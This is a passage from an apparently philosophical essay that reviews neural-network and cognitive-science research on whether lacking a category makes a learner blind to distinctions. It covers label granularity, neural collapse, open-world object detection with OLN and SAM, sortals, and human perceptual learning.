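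A label chosen from eight classes carries at most 3 bits of information per photograph, while one chosen from the usual 1,000 carries almost 10. Yet networks trained on eight classes resembled activity in the higher visual areas of people and monkeys at least as closely as networks trained on 1,000. They also came closer to human judgements of similarity for 82 per cent of 1,854 kinds of object. Researchers had collected these judgements by asking people to pick the odd one out of three pictures.

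Mehta and Bonner did not get the same result as coarse training when they kept only the main dimensions of the 1,000-class representation, so the coarsely trained networks were not simply blurred versions of the finely trained one. The choice of classes also mattered, since networks trained on classes based on raw pixels were less like the brain than untrained networks. The labels therefore reorganised which things looked similar, which is more than the weak thesis allows. But the human judgements compared objects of different kinds, such as a gorilla and an engine, so a network could match them well without being able to tell two martens apart. Mehta and Bonner accept that fine-grained recognition needs more learning than a few broad distinctions can provide.

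In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse a network learns fine labels after training on coarse ones. In each run, they trained a vision transformer on a large collection of photographs, using labels from a different level of a hierarchy. They then trained it further to recognise the 1,000 kinds in the standard ImageNet test.

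| Number of labels in the initial training | Accuracy on 1,000 kinds after further training |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5% |
| 5,995 | 81.3% |
| 2,281 | 80.3% |
| 519 | 77.5% |
| 160 | 75.5% |
| 38 | 72.8% |

Every step towards coarser labels lowered the final accuracy. A network with no initial training reached 77.9 per cent, so initial training with 519 labels or fewer brought no benefit, even though it meant the network was trained on about ten times as many pictures. Because the further training could change the weights, these figures measure how good a starting point the first labels provided. Unlike probe accuracies, they do not show what the representation contained before training on the finer labels.

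Hong and colleagues also proved, in a mathematical model, that a network trained on coarse labels can fail to learn distinguishing features. In the model, every ordinary picture of a dog has patches with a feature that all these dogs share and patches with a feature peculiar to its breed. Each breed's feature appears in only a fraction of the pictures, so the network learns the shared feature faster. Once that feature is enough to get the label right, the loss is close to zero and further training changes the network little. Even after very long training, the network still misclassifies unusual dogs that lack the shared feature. If it is trained on breed labels instead, it learns both kinds of feature and classifies the unusual dogs correctly.

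The proof concerns a two-layer network trained without any unusual dogs. It covers only the network's answers, so a probe might still find traces of the breed inside the network. But it shows that a network can lose a distinction without discarding it, if the network stops learning before the distinction matters.

### When a class collapses to a point

Training often continues after a network has classified every training picture correctly. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues found that the last-layer representations of pictures with the same label then draw together towards a single point. They called this *neural collapse*. A common measure of it is

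NC₁ = (1/*C*) Tr(Σ*w* Σ*b*⁺)

where *C* is the number of classes, Σ*w* describes the spread within classes, and Σ*b*⁺ is the (pseudo)inverse of the spread between them. NC₁ falls towards zero as training goes on. If it reached zero, the last layer would no longer distinguish Dalmatians from poodles, exactly as the strong thesis says.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, examined what remains just before that limit. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. Early in training, the last layer of their network formed ten clusters, one for each original class, although it had only five labels. These later merged into five, as neural collapse predicts, but each of the five still contained two smaller clusters.

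To find out how much information the small clusters held, Yang and colleagues had a program divide each label's pictures into two groups without seeing the original classes. They then trained a linear classifier on those groups. It sorted new pictures into the ten original classes with over 93 per cent accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. If the network had kept only the information in the five labels, accuracy would have been at most 50 per cent. The fine structure was still there after 1,000 passes through the training pictures.

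The strong thesis is testable only if having a category for a kind means more than being able to discriminate it, for example giving all its members the same answer. A defender of the thesis might reply that this network had a category for airplanes, since it grouped them together without a label. But if every cluster counts as a category, no learner could discriminate a kind without having its category, and the thesis would be true by definition.

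#### Lookalikes merge first

Airplanes and dogs are easy to tell apart. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on 20 natural groups of five similar classes each. Some classes stayed distinct, but bicycles became mixed up with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. When they grouped the same classes at random instead, the classes in each group stayed much better separated.

Two proofs suggest why. Yang and colleagues analysed a simple network with four clusters of data under two labels, much like the four breeds, and showed that training leaves clusters with the same label well apart. The clusters in their model have no feature in common, so the network has to respond to each cluster's own features to get the labels right. In the model used by Hong and colleagues, the breeds share a feature that is enough by itself to get the label right. A network is therefore more likely to keep a distinction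 that the labels ignore when it needs the distinguishing features for some other purpose than when a shared feature is enough.

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, found a related pattern in classification accuracy. Networks that had to separate animals from vehicles gained nothing from learning cats, dogs, cars and trucks as four classes. Networks that had to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars consistently did better with the four labels. In the second task, the network needs the boundaries between the four classes to give its answer. The number of labels therefore does not determine what a network must learn, because the same number of labels can group things in very different ways.

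The difference between pine martens and stone martens is much more like that between crabs and lobsters than that between airplanes and dogs, so the size learner may have trouble telling them apart. It may well learn to recognise martens in general, since the kind of animal is a good clue to size in a photograph without a ruler. But the throat patch does not help it judge size, because both species are medium-sized.

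#### Learning a distinction and then losing it

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, tracked how much a network knew about classes that its labels ignored. They defined the usable information that a representation *Z* holds about *Y* as

*I*ᵤ(*Z*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *L*

where *H*(*Y*) is the initial uncertainty about *Y*, and *L* is the loss, in bits, when a small separate network reads *Y* from *Z* on new examples. They also used CIFAR-10, but with only two labels, each covering five arbitrary classes. Usable information about the ten classes rose early in training. Around the hundredth pass through the pictures it began to fall, and it ended at the one bit that the labels themselves supplied.

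The fall depended on how Kleinman and colleagues trained the network. With the same labels, it disappeared when they made much smaller adjustments to the weights or averaged each adjustment over many more pictures.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who used the same type of network and the same pictures and found the original classes intact. One possible reason is that two labels omit 2.3 bits about the class, while five omit only 1. The methods of measurement also differ. A small decoder can easily miss a difference that has become tiny compared with the gap between labels, but that gap does not affect a program that searches within each label. Usable information is a lower bound on what the representation contains, so the network that Kleinman and colleagues studied may have kept a trace of the ten classes that their decoder could not use. In both studies,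 the structure of the pictures appears first and the effect of the labels appears later.

Whether fine structure survives also depends on the network's architecture. Yang and colleagues found that it survived in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in the older VGG.

#### Objectives that reward collapse

The usual loss is indifferent to distinctions within a label. *Supervised contrastive learning* is not. It pulls together the representations of pictures with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The pulling part of the loss grows with

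‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁺)‖²

where *x* and *x*⁺ are two pictures with the same label and *f* gives their representations. It reaches its minimum only when every picture in a class has the same representation, so here the objective does push the network to lose the breeds.

*Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) kept the labels but changed this objective. It added a term that pushes pictures of the same class apart, and another network that learned to reconstruct the details that vary within a class. Classifiers built on the resulting representations were 11.1 percentage points better at recognising subclasses, on average across five collections of pictures. Spreading the pictures out was not enough by itself, because a network could scatter them at random within a class. In one comparison, two representations that were both spread out differed by 35.4 points in subclass recognition.

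This is strong evidence against blaming the categories alone, because the loss of distinctions changed while the labels stayed the same. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives similar advice and also reports better transfer to new tasks from balancing variation within classes against variation between them. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) shows that collapse in the final layer need not extend to lower layers, which can learn features of subclasses that the final layer lacks.

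### Pictures that a network treats as the same

A probe can only test for distinctions that the experimenter has thought of. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found a way to see what a network ignores without deciding in advance what to test. They made *model metamers*, physically different inputs that produce almost the same activations at some stage of a network.

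To make one, they recorded the activations *h*ₖ(*x*) that a natural picture *x* produced at stage *k*. They then started from random noise *z* and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce the distance

‖*h*ₖ(*z*) − *h*ₖ(*x*)‖ / ‖*h*ₖ(*x*)‖

while the network's weights stayed fixed. They accepted the result only if the two sets of activations matched far better than those of random pairs of pictures, and if the network gave both the same label. Later stages then match too, because they have only stage *k* to work from. Earlier stages can still differ.

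Groups of about 20 people then tried to sort the metamers into 16 categories, such as types of animal and vehicle. They recognised the metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the original pictures. Metamers from late stages often looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance. Accuracy fell in this way for all ten standard image networks in the main experiments. It also fell for two networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise to human listeners.

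This effect does not require category labels. Feather and colleagues tested four networks trained without labels to represent different views of the same picture similarly. Metamers from these networks' late layers were about as hard to recognise as those from networks trained with labels.

Some changes to training and architecture made metamers easier for people to recognise. In *adversarial training*, the trainer alters each picture slightly to mislead the network, and the network learns to give the right label anyway. This helped considerably, though the metamers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures. Random changes of the same size did not help. A design that reduced aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a network samples a picture too coarsely, helped mainly at intermediate stages. Training networks to rely less on texture did not help.

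Other networks usually failed to recognise the late metamers of a standard network, even when they had learned the same labels. Each network therefore ignores some differences that other networks do not, and the labels cannot be the only cause of what it ignores. Feather and colleagues did not compare coarse labels with fine ones, so the labels may still contribute.

The late stages of a network cannot distinguish a dog from a metamer that looks like static, which is in one respect a worse failure than the strong thesis predicts. But the metamers support that thesis only weakly, because the failure was not caused by the lack of a category for static, and nothing in the network's training dealt with such images.

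A network trained on labels can also represent natural pictures of unfamiliar kinds much like pictures of familiar ones. *LAVA* (2022) gives examples in which such a network represented a bench much like an oxcart, and an orange much like a robin. This looks more like what the strong thesis describes, with an unfamiliar kind absorbed into a familiar one. However, these individual examples do not show how often this happens or whether earlier layers still held the difference.

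### When a missing category does cause blindness

A network must lose the distinction if it has no room for it. Let *Y* be the label "dog" or "cat", *B* the breed and *R* a layer that can carry at most *K* bits. Since the breed determines the label,

*I*(*B*;*R*) = *I*(*Y*;*R*) + *I*(*B*;*R*|*Y*) ≤ *K*

A layer that identifies the label perfectly uses 1 bit to do so, which leaves at most *K* − 1 bits for telling breeds apart. With *K* = 1, the strong thesis is true of that layer. Real layers are much larger. The last layer in the experiment by Kleinman and colleagues had 512 entries, so lack of space does not explain why it lost the ten classes. But real pictures also contain far more than one bit of information beyond the label, and Räz points out that the features a network learns compete for limited room. Pirovano and colleagues found that networks with few units tended to do better on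 a coarse task when trained on the coarse labels directly, whereas larger networks tended to benefit from the finer labels.

A network can lose a distinction even when it has spare capacity to represent it. Kleinman and colleagues trained small networks to reach for whichever of two targets, one red and one green, matched the dominant colour of a checkerboard. The targets swapped sides at random, so a network had to determine the dominant colour to choose between left and right, but no longer needed the colour once it had the direction. After training, the last layer held almost complete information about direction and almost none about colour, whether it had three units or 20.

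That network's answers depend on colour, so it would be odd to call it blind to colour. Only its last layer has lost the colour, and any further task that needed colour but had to start from that layer would fail. Earlier categories can also have a lasting effect. When Kleinman and colleagues first trained the network to report the colour and then switched to the direction, the last layer still carried information about colour at the end. Two learners that now have the same categories can therefore differ in what they discriminate, because one of them used to have different ones.

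Longer training makes loss more likely when the objective or the training method favours compact representations, but loss is not guaranteed, since clusters survived even after 1,000 passes. A missing category is most likely to cause blindness when the kinds look alike, the labels can be learned from features they share, and the task can use only a late layer of a network that has trained for a long time. A missing category does not always cause blindness, because the networks of Ahn and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues still separated kinds that shared a label throughout training.

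The size learner meets the condition about lookalikes, so classifying throats from its last layer may well be little better than guessing. Its first layers, which detect patches of colour, probably still respond differently to yellow and white fur. If the odd-one-out test can use those layers, the size learner could pass it without having learned that there are two species.

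## Whether categories decide what counts as an object

Before a learner can tell a pine marten from a stone marten, it usually has to separate the animal from the leaves around it. The networks in the earlier experiments had little need to do this, because each photograph had a single label and a network could use any part of the picture to predict it. The strong thesis also implies that a learner cannot single out things of a kind for which it has no category. Philosophers have argued over a similar claim about people, and engineers have tested something close to it on object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a photograph.

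### What a pointing finger picks out

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) observed that someone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of a rabbit and at a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Adding the word "rabbit" seems to help the listener know what to count as one thing. Philosophers call a concept that does this a *sortal*. "Cat" expresses a sortal, since "how many cats are there?" has an answer. "Brown thing" does not, because a brown chair has brown legs and brown surfaces, and the phrase doesn't determine which of these to count.

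The philosopher David Wiggins treated a sortal as the answer to the question "what is it?". Newstead explains in *Singling Out Objects without Sortals* that, for Wiggins, a sortal also helps settle whether a thing seen now is the same one seen before. A dog cannot turn into a cat, so if you leave a dog in the garage and return to find a cat, it is a different animal.

*Sortalism about thought* is the view that nobody can single out a thing in thought without a sortal concept. In *Why and How Not to Be a Sortalist about Thought*, Goodman (2012) separates two problems that sortalists use to support this view. In the statue problem, melting a bronze statue would destroy the statue but not the piece of bronze, so two objects seem to be in exactly the same place, and pointing does not determine which one is meant. This argument persuades only people who accept that two objects can occupy the same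 place. The part-whole problem does not depend on that assumption. A statue overlaps with its head and its front surface, and a viewer cannot see where it ends at the back, so something must determine that the viewer is thinking of the whole statue.

Goodman still rejects sortalism about thought, because people can wonder what a thing is. Someone who sees a shape behind some foliage and thinks "what is that?" is thinking about a particular thing. Two people can also disagree about whether a white object in the grass is a frightened rabbit or a ball of wool, and to do so both must have singled it out. A sortalist might reply that a mistaken concept can imply a correct one, since a person who takes a dog for a cat is still thinking of an animal, but this reply does not cover someone who takes a statue for a man sitting very still.

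Newstead describes a museum visitor, Sam, who is holding a Japanese eel trap and has no idea what it is for. Sam knows which item he is thinking about, largely because he knows where it is. Newstead concludes only that Sam doesn't need the specific sortal, "eel trap". Sam may still need a general one, since he can at least tell that the thing is a sort of basket. Newstead adds that the objection may not apply to Wiggins, who required only that a suitable sortal exist, not that the thinker possess it.

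These arguments are about thought, but they also count against the strong thesis. It is hard to see how people could look at a thing of unknown kind and ask what it was if they could not perceptually single it out. But adults have thousands of other categories that might help them single it out.

### Objects before kinds

On the opposing view, vision picks out objects first and classification comes afterwards. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn supported this view with experiments in which people kept track of several dots moving among identical ones. Because the dots were all of one kind, people cannot have used kinds to tell them apart. The philosopher John Campbell argues that conscious attention can fix on a thing without the help of a sortal. Weiskopf, in *Observational concepts*, suggests that vision may divide the scene into objects and tag each one, so that the conceptual system can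 then apply a concept to whatever has that tag. On this account, a person who has the tagged percept of a tree sees the tree, but sees it *as* a tree only when the concept is attached as well.

Infants provide a better test than adults because they have few categories for kinds. Goodman describes an experiment by Spelke and colleagues (1995) with four-month-olds and two screens. A rod came out from behind the left screen and went back, then an identical rod did the same on the right. Nothing crossed the gap between the screens. When the experimenters removed the screens, the infants looked longer if there was only one rod, which suggests they had expected two. Xu and Carey (1996) then used a single screen. A ball came out on one side and a bottle on the other. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when only one object was left, but ten-month-olds did not. Infants apparently use gaps in space to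 count objects months before they use differences in kind.

Xu, Carey and Welch (1999) found a result that fits the intermediate thesis, although part of it suits the strong thesis better. Newstead reports that ten-month-olds treated a toy truck sitting on a toy duck as one object and expected the two to move together, while older children expected them to separate. If the older children differed because they knew about ducks and trucks, then acquiring those categories had changed what they counted as an object. But the younger infants also counted two objects once they had seen the parts move separately, so they were able to single out a duck and had only lacked a cue.

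Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, argues that vision must supply objects before a child can acquire concepts. He starts from John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man in a room follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols and never learns what they mean. Connecting a camera to the room would only give him more symbols. Müller thinks a newborn would be in the same position if its eyes supplied only raw signals. Yet children do learn to see, so something innate must turn the signals into a scene containing distinct objects. Acquired concepts cannot do this, because a child needs the objects in order to acquire the concepts. Müller concludes that vision contains a module whose content is encapsulated, in Fodor's sense, and does not depend on concepts. He expects this content to be sparse, like the picture on a badly tuned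 black-and-white television. Fodor was willing to include dogs in it, but Müller would include edges and surfaces and leave dogs out.

Müller makes a good case that people must be able to perceive some objects before they acquire any concepts. But he allows that concepts might influence the module once a person has them, so his argument does not rule out that categories change how adults perceive objects. The claim about innateness is also open to doubt. According to Sloutsky's *Mechanisms of Cognitive Development* (2010), Johnson (2010) argued that edge detection may develop before birth, but that infants learn to perceive a partly hidden object as one thing only afterwards. At first they need several cues at once, such as aligned edges and common motion.

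### How a detector learns to ignore things

Many object detectors also seem to find things first and classify them afterwards. A *proposal network* suggests boxes that might contain something, and a classifier then names the contents. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) writes each proposal as

[*x*, *y*, *w*, *h*, *s*]

where *x* and *y* give the centre of the box, *w* and *h* its width and height, and *s* is an *objectness* score between 0 and 1, the network's confidence that the box contains an object. If the proposal network never suggests a box for something, the classifier has no chance to identify it.

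The training, however, brings categories into the first step. The people who prepare the photographs draw boxes around things on a fixed list, such as people, cars and dogs. If giraffes are not on the list, a giraffe gets no box, and the training program treats it as background, like the grass. For each region of a photograph, the usual loss is

−ln *s* if the region matches a box

−ln(1 − *s*) if it does not

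A network that gives the giraffe a score of 0.9 has a loss of 2.3 on that region. Lowering the score to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.1, so training pushes the score down.

More generally, suppose that people drew boxes around a fraction *q* of the regions with a certain appearance. The average loss on those regions is

−*q* ln *s* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*)

which is smallest when *s* = *q*. The network therefore learns the probability that someone drew a box around a region, which is not the same as the probability that the region contains an object. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* blames this practice in part for the failure of detectors to learn what objects in general look like.

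A detector might miss a giraffe because it has no category for giraffes or because it was trained to reject them. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by keeping the list of categories fixed and changing how training treats objects outside that list.

### Finding objects without learning to classify

In *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained several models on COCO, a collection of photographs with boxes for 80 classes of object. They used only the boxes for 20 classes, then measured how many objects from the other 60 the models could find. In this experiment, the standard model, Faster R-CNN, learned to separate objects in the 20 classes from background, but not to tell the classes apart.

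Kim and colleagues' own model, the Object Localization Network (OLN), estimates how well a box fits an object instead of deciding whether the box contains one. Its first stage estimates how well centred a region is on an object. Its second stage estimates the *intersection over union*:

IoU = area that both boxes share / area that the boxes cover together

OLN learns only from regions that overlap a box drawn by an annotator. If giraffes are not on the list of labelled categories, a giraffe standing by itself never enters the loss, so training does not lower its score. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 10 by 10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 units of area and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67.

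Kim and colleagues also trained a filtered version of Faster R-CNN, which used the boxes for the 60 unlisted classes only to keep those objects out of the background examples. The table gives each model's average recall on the unlisted classes, which is the percentage of those objects it finds, averaged over looser and stricter standards of fit.

| Model | With 10 boxes per photograph | With 100 boxes | With 1,000 boxes |
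|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 11.7 | 25.5 | 42.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, filtered | 13.3 | 28.7 | 44.3 |
| OLN | 17.7 | 32.7 | 45.1 |

None of these models had a category for giraffes, so the lack of one cannot explain why their results differ. With 100 boxes, keeping unlisted objects out of the background examples recovered 3.2 percentage points, and scoring boxes by fit instead of classifying them recovered another 4. The filtered model probably still did worse than OLN because it had to learn what distinguishes the 20 listed classes from grass and sky. It could do that with features such as faces and wheels, which a refrigerator doesn't have.

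Other comparisons support the same conclusion. When Kim and colleagues added a classifier to both stages of OLN, its recall with 100 boxes fell from 32.7 to 26.5 per cent, close to that of the standard detector. Simply giving Faster R-CNN far fewer background examples lowered its recall to 21.8 per cent, since a network learning a yes-or-no decision needs many examples of both answers.

With 1,000 boxes, the difference between the models almost disappears, but that many boxes will cover much of any photograph. The result is therefore limited evidence for the claim, which a defender of the weak thesis might make, that Faster R-CNN had found the unlisted objects all along and merely ranked them low. An older method called MCG, which relies largely on hand-designed cues such as edges, reached 43.8 per cent with 1,000 boxes and 24.9 per cent with 100. After training on 20 classes, Faster R-CNN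 was therefore hardly better than MCG at finding objects outside those classes.

Listed classes still seem to have an advantage. When the test covered all 80 classes, OLN's recall with 100 boxes was 46.1 per cent. The advantage cannot come from class labels, because OLN never received them. It may come from training in fitting boxes to objects of the listed classes, or those classes may just be easier to find.

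Recall does not measure whether a model also draws boxes where there is no object. Kim and colleagues therefore drew boxes around every object in 109 frames of robot video, 1,277 objects in all, and measured average precision, which penalises false boxes. A version of OLN that also predicts outlines scored 26.4, against 11.4 for a comparable standard detector. Some of its mistakes resemble the part-whole problem, such as boxing the handle and the head of a cleaning brush as two objects.

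#### Rare kinds and later detectors

A detector can also fail to find objects that belong to categories it has learned. In LVIS, a dataset with a very long list of classes, the rare ones have at most ten training examples each. Kim and colleagues kept a standard detector's classifier but replaced its proposal network with the first stage of OLN. On rare classes, average recall rose from 14.6 to 19.9 per cent and average precision from 13.0 to 16.4, while recall on frequent classes fell from 41.9 to 41.4. The original detector had a category for each rare class but still missed objects that it could have found with better proposals, so having a category is not enough to single out its members.

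Later work has tried to improve on OLN. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* argues that OLN only partly solves the problem, because its designers must still choose carefully how much overlap counts as a match. Kalluri (2024), in *Open-world Instance Segmentation*, reports that a method that first finds parts and then groups them into objects outperforms OLN on the same split of 20 and 60 classes. Konan, Liang and Yin (2022), in *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals*, report that models get much worse at classification when they must also propose unlisted objects. This suggests that finding and classifying objects compete for the same features, at least in those models.

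*Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (Singh, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reintroduces rejection. Its method searches each image for regions that really are background and trains the network not to detect objects there, so the list of classes no longer determines what the network learns to reject.

### Segmenting whatever a user points at

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, works without a list of categories. The user clicks on a point or draws a box, and the model returns a *mask*, the set of pixels that belong to the thing there. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) describes this as separating localisation from classification, and notes that SAM could not take a word as a prompt for what to segment. SAM 2 extended the method to video. According to *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025), it can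 follow a user-selected object without recognising the object's category.

Pointing is as ambiguous for these models as Quine found it to be for people. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a click on a bicycle's tyre, which could mean the tyre or the whole bicycle. The original SAM can return a mask for each. SAM 2 also predicts several masks and, if the user adds no further clicks, continues with the one with the highest predicted fit. A system can therefore outline both the tyre and the bicycle without a concept of a bicycle, and leave the choice between them for later.

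Further clicks can help settle which object the user means, as a sortal would. Across 37 collections of images, the average overlap between SAM's mask and the correct one was 58.5 per cent after one click, 77.0 after three and 82.1 after five. Some of this gain must come from cleaner edges rather than from picking out the right object.

### Segmenting by name

SAM 3, which Carion and colleagues introduced in November 2025, accepts a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a separate mask for every matching object. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) summarises the calculation as

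*M* = *σ*(*φ*(*I*, *s*))

where *I* is the image, *s* is the phrase, *φ* gives each pixel a score, and *σ* turns the scores into probabilities. Which objects the model finds therefore depends on the concept as well as on the photograph.

Carion and colleagues say that SAM 3 decouples recognition from localisation, but this is true only in a limited sense. An encoder first represents the photograph without using the phrase. A second component then adjusts that representation to suit the phrase, and only after that do 200 *object queries* search it for individual objects. A separate *presence token* judges whether the concept appears anywhere in the photograph. The score of each query is

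*P*(query matches phrase) = *P*(query matches phrase | concept is present) × *P*(concept is present)

The presence token handles the judgment about the whole scene, but the queries search for things of the named kind from the start. When someone asks for giraffes, SAM 3 doesn't find all the objects first and then check which are giraffes, as a two-stage detector roughly does. Whether a system finds objects before it classifies them therefore depends on its design. SAM 3 can also single out an object from a click, without a phrase, so one system can pick out objects with or without a concept.

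Judging presence separately helped mainly with recognition. In a comparison of shorter training runs, the presence token raised the score for judging whether the concept was there from 0.77 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The score for locating objects fell slightly, from 65.4 to 63.4 out of 100.

The phrase resembles the belief *B* that a plain classifier lacks, because it changes the processing while the photograph and the weights stay the same. But it specifies only what to look for, not what is true, so its effect is closer to that of an instruction to attend to something than to synchronic penetration by a belief.

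Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 struggles with specialised concepts, such as types of aircraft and medical terms, when its training has not covered them. They add that generalising to new concepts is harder than segmenting objects without classes in new kinds of images. We would expect this if the model could often single out an object whose name it had barely learned.

Another of their results supports this interpretation. On LVIS photographs that contained the requested kind of object, SAM 3's average precision was 54.7 when it was given the name and 76.0 when it was given a box around one example instead. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the box already marks one correct answer in the same photograph. But an example evidently can also help the model find objects that it misses when given only the name.

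### Separating objects without labels

Neither OLN nor SAM learned what an object is from photographs alone, because their training included boxes or masks. Self-supervised models are a harder test because they train without labels, boxes or masks. Caron and colleagues reported in 2021 that DINO, a self-supervised network that learned by matching different crops of the same photograph, developed attention maps that traced the outlines of the main objects. If machines are relevant to Müller's argument at all, this is evidence against the need for an innate module that picks out objects, since DINO's weights started out random. Müller could reply that its designers built in some structure through the architecture and the choice of crops. Training photographs also tend to show one thing near the middle, so the network may have learned to outline the photographer's intended subject.

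Carion and colleagues (2025) provide less direct evidence. They built versions of SAM 3 on different image encoders and trained each version on the same masks and phrases. Two of the encoders had been pretrained without labels. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, scored 35.3 on a combined measure of recognition and localisation, and Hiera, the encoder used in SAM 2, scored 32.8. An encoder pretrained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs scored 38.1 with the same text encoder as the other two, and 43.2 with its own.

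Learning from text therefore helped, but the self-supervised encoders were not far behind when the text encoder was the same. The self-supervised representations were a good starting point for learning to segment objects, but the results do not show that the encoders had already separated the objects, because the later training supplied masks. The measure also includes recognition, which gives an advantage to an encoder that has learned from text.

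### A missing category or trained rejection

The strong thesis is false of how at least some networks single out objects. OLN found many objects from classes it had no category for, and SAM can outline things without classifying them. A learner whose only category is "object" can single out a giraffe without having a category for giraffes, which the strong thesis says is impossible. The thesis therefore fails even if, as a defender might say, these models have that general category. Xu and Carey take a similar view of infants, arguing that "physical object" is itself a sortal.

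Closed-list detectors miss unlisted objects at least partly because they are trained to reject whatever is outside the list. The clearest evidence is that the filtered version of Faster R-CNN found more unlisted objects than the standard version, although both had the same list and the same kind of classifier. OLN found still more, which suggests that learning to decide between "listed" and "background" also hurts the detection of unlisted objects, even when the background examples contain none.

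A model can be trained to reject things that are absent from an image without getting worse at locating objects. Carion and colleagues trained versions of SAM 3 with up to 30 "hard negatives" per image, which are phrases for things that were not in the photograph but that an earlier version of the model had wrongly detected there. The score for judging whether a concept was present rose from 0.44 to 0.68, while the score for locating objects barely changed, from 62.4 to 62.8. These rejections were correct, whereas a detector with a closed list of categories that omits giraffes has to reject giraffes that are in plain view.

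OLN may still miss some objects because it lacks a category for them. To find out how many, an experimenter could train another copy with boxes for all 80 classes and compare the two on the 60 classes that the first copy never learned. But the second copy would also have had more practice at fitting boxes to objects in those 60 classes, so a better result would not prove that the categories were responsible.

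A missing box can be misleading, because a detector may have learned to ignore an animal that it can discriminate. Suppose that a detector's list includes pine martens but not stone martens, and that both animals appear often in its training photographs. To score pine martens high and stone martens low, the detector must respond to the difference between a yellow throat and a white one. It would then ignore stone martens *because* it could discriminate them. A detector that had never encountered a stone marten would probably take it for a pine marten and draw a box around it. An experimenter could test the first detector by painting a stone marten's throat yellow in the photograph and checking whether a box appears.

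## What systems learn to perceive without being given the categories

Fodor wanted to know whether music theory or the hours of listening changed how music sounds. The same question arises for categories, because anyone who learns to sort martens also looks at many martens. An experimenter can separate the effect of the categories from the effect of exposure by keeping the exposure the same and either removing the categories or replacing them.

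The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) defines perceptual learning as a long-lasting change in perception that results from practice or experience. Some of it comes from deliberate training, as when radiologists learn to read scans, and some from mere exposure.

### Same pictures, different lessons

Burnston describes an experiment in which Folstein, Gauthier and Palmeri (2010) showed volunteers cartoon creatures in which certain features went together, such as a wing shape with a head shape. The volunteers judged how well each creature was centred on the screen, and nobody mentioned categories. Afterwards, they learned to sort new creatures faster when the categories matched the correlations they had seen. Exposure without categories had therefore made some categories easier to learn than others, but the experiment did not measure how well the volunteers could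 tell creatures apart.

Goldstone (1994) did measure discrimination, using squares that varied in both brightness and size. He divided the same range of squares into categories in different ways. People who learned categories based on brightness became more sensitive to differences in brightness and less sensitive to differences in size. Exposure alone does not explain this, because the squares varied in both respects. The design resembles that of the marten experiment, and the result favours the intermediate thesis.

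In another version, the squares varied in brightness and saturation (how vivid a colour is). People normally cannot attend to one of these without the other. After training on categories that depended on only one, the volunteers began to separate them, though the effect was smaller than with brightness and size. This comes closer to the strong thesis, since the volunteers learned to isolate a dimension they previously could not. But they could presumably see before training that two squares differed, even if they could not tell in which respect.

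### Can a belief teach perception?

Feedback in these experiments indicated which squares belonged together but did not describe what the members of a category looked like. Many philosophers think that beliefs about appearance can also shape perception over time. Burnston argues that they cannot. He begins with two conditions for such influence. The learner must hold the belief before learning to perceive the category, and the belief must be specific enough to inform what the learner comes to perceive.

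Many useful beliefs fail the second condition. Suppose someone tells you that the "glunks" are on the left side of a room. This may help you learn to recognise glunks, but it would help in the same way whatever glunks looked like. Burnston calls such a belief a *causal precursor*. It leads the learner to the right objects, and perceptual learning then depends on the objects themselves.

A belief that describes glunks seems more promising, but Burnston thinks it runs into a dilemma:

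1. If beliefs about appearance shape perceptual learning, they must specify what the learner comes to perceive.
2. To be of any help, they must mention features that the learner can already perceive.
3. Perceptual learning produces something new, which the learner could not perceive before.
4. The beliefs that help therefore do not specify what the learner comes to perceive.

Chicken sexing illustrates the second step. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) showed novices where to look on a day-old chick and told them that the relevant part was convex in males and concave in females. The novices improved almost at once because they could already see convex and concave shapes, but they did not reach expert level. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that reaching it would also require extensive practice with examples.

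Sowden, Davies and Roling (2000) found that practice with X-ray images taught novices more than the instructions did. They told the novices that abnormalities appeared as dots. Those who practised on dots brighter than the background became able to see fainter bright dots, but did not improve on dark ones. Those who practised on dark dots improved only at seeing dark ones. Both groups had the same belief about dots, so the belief cannot explain why they acquired different abilities.

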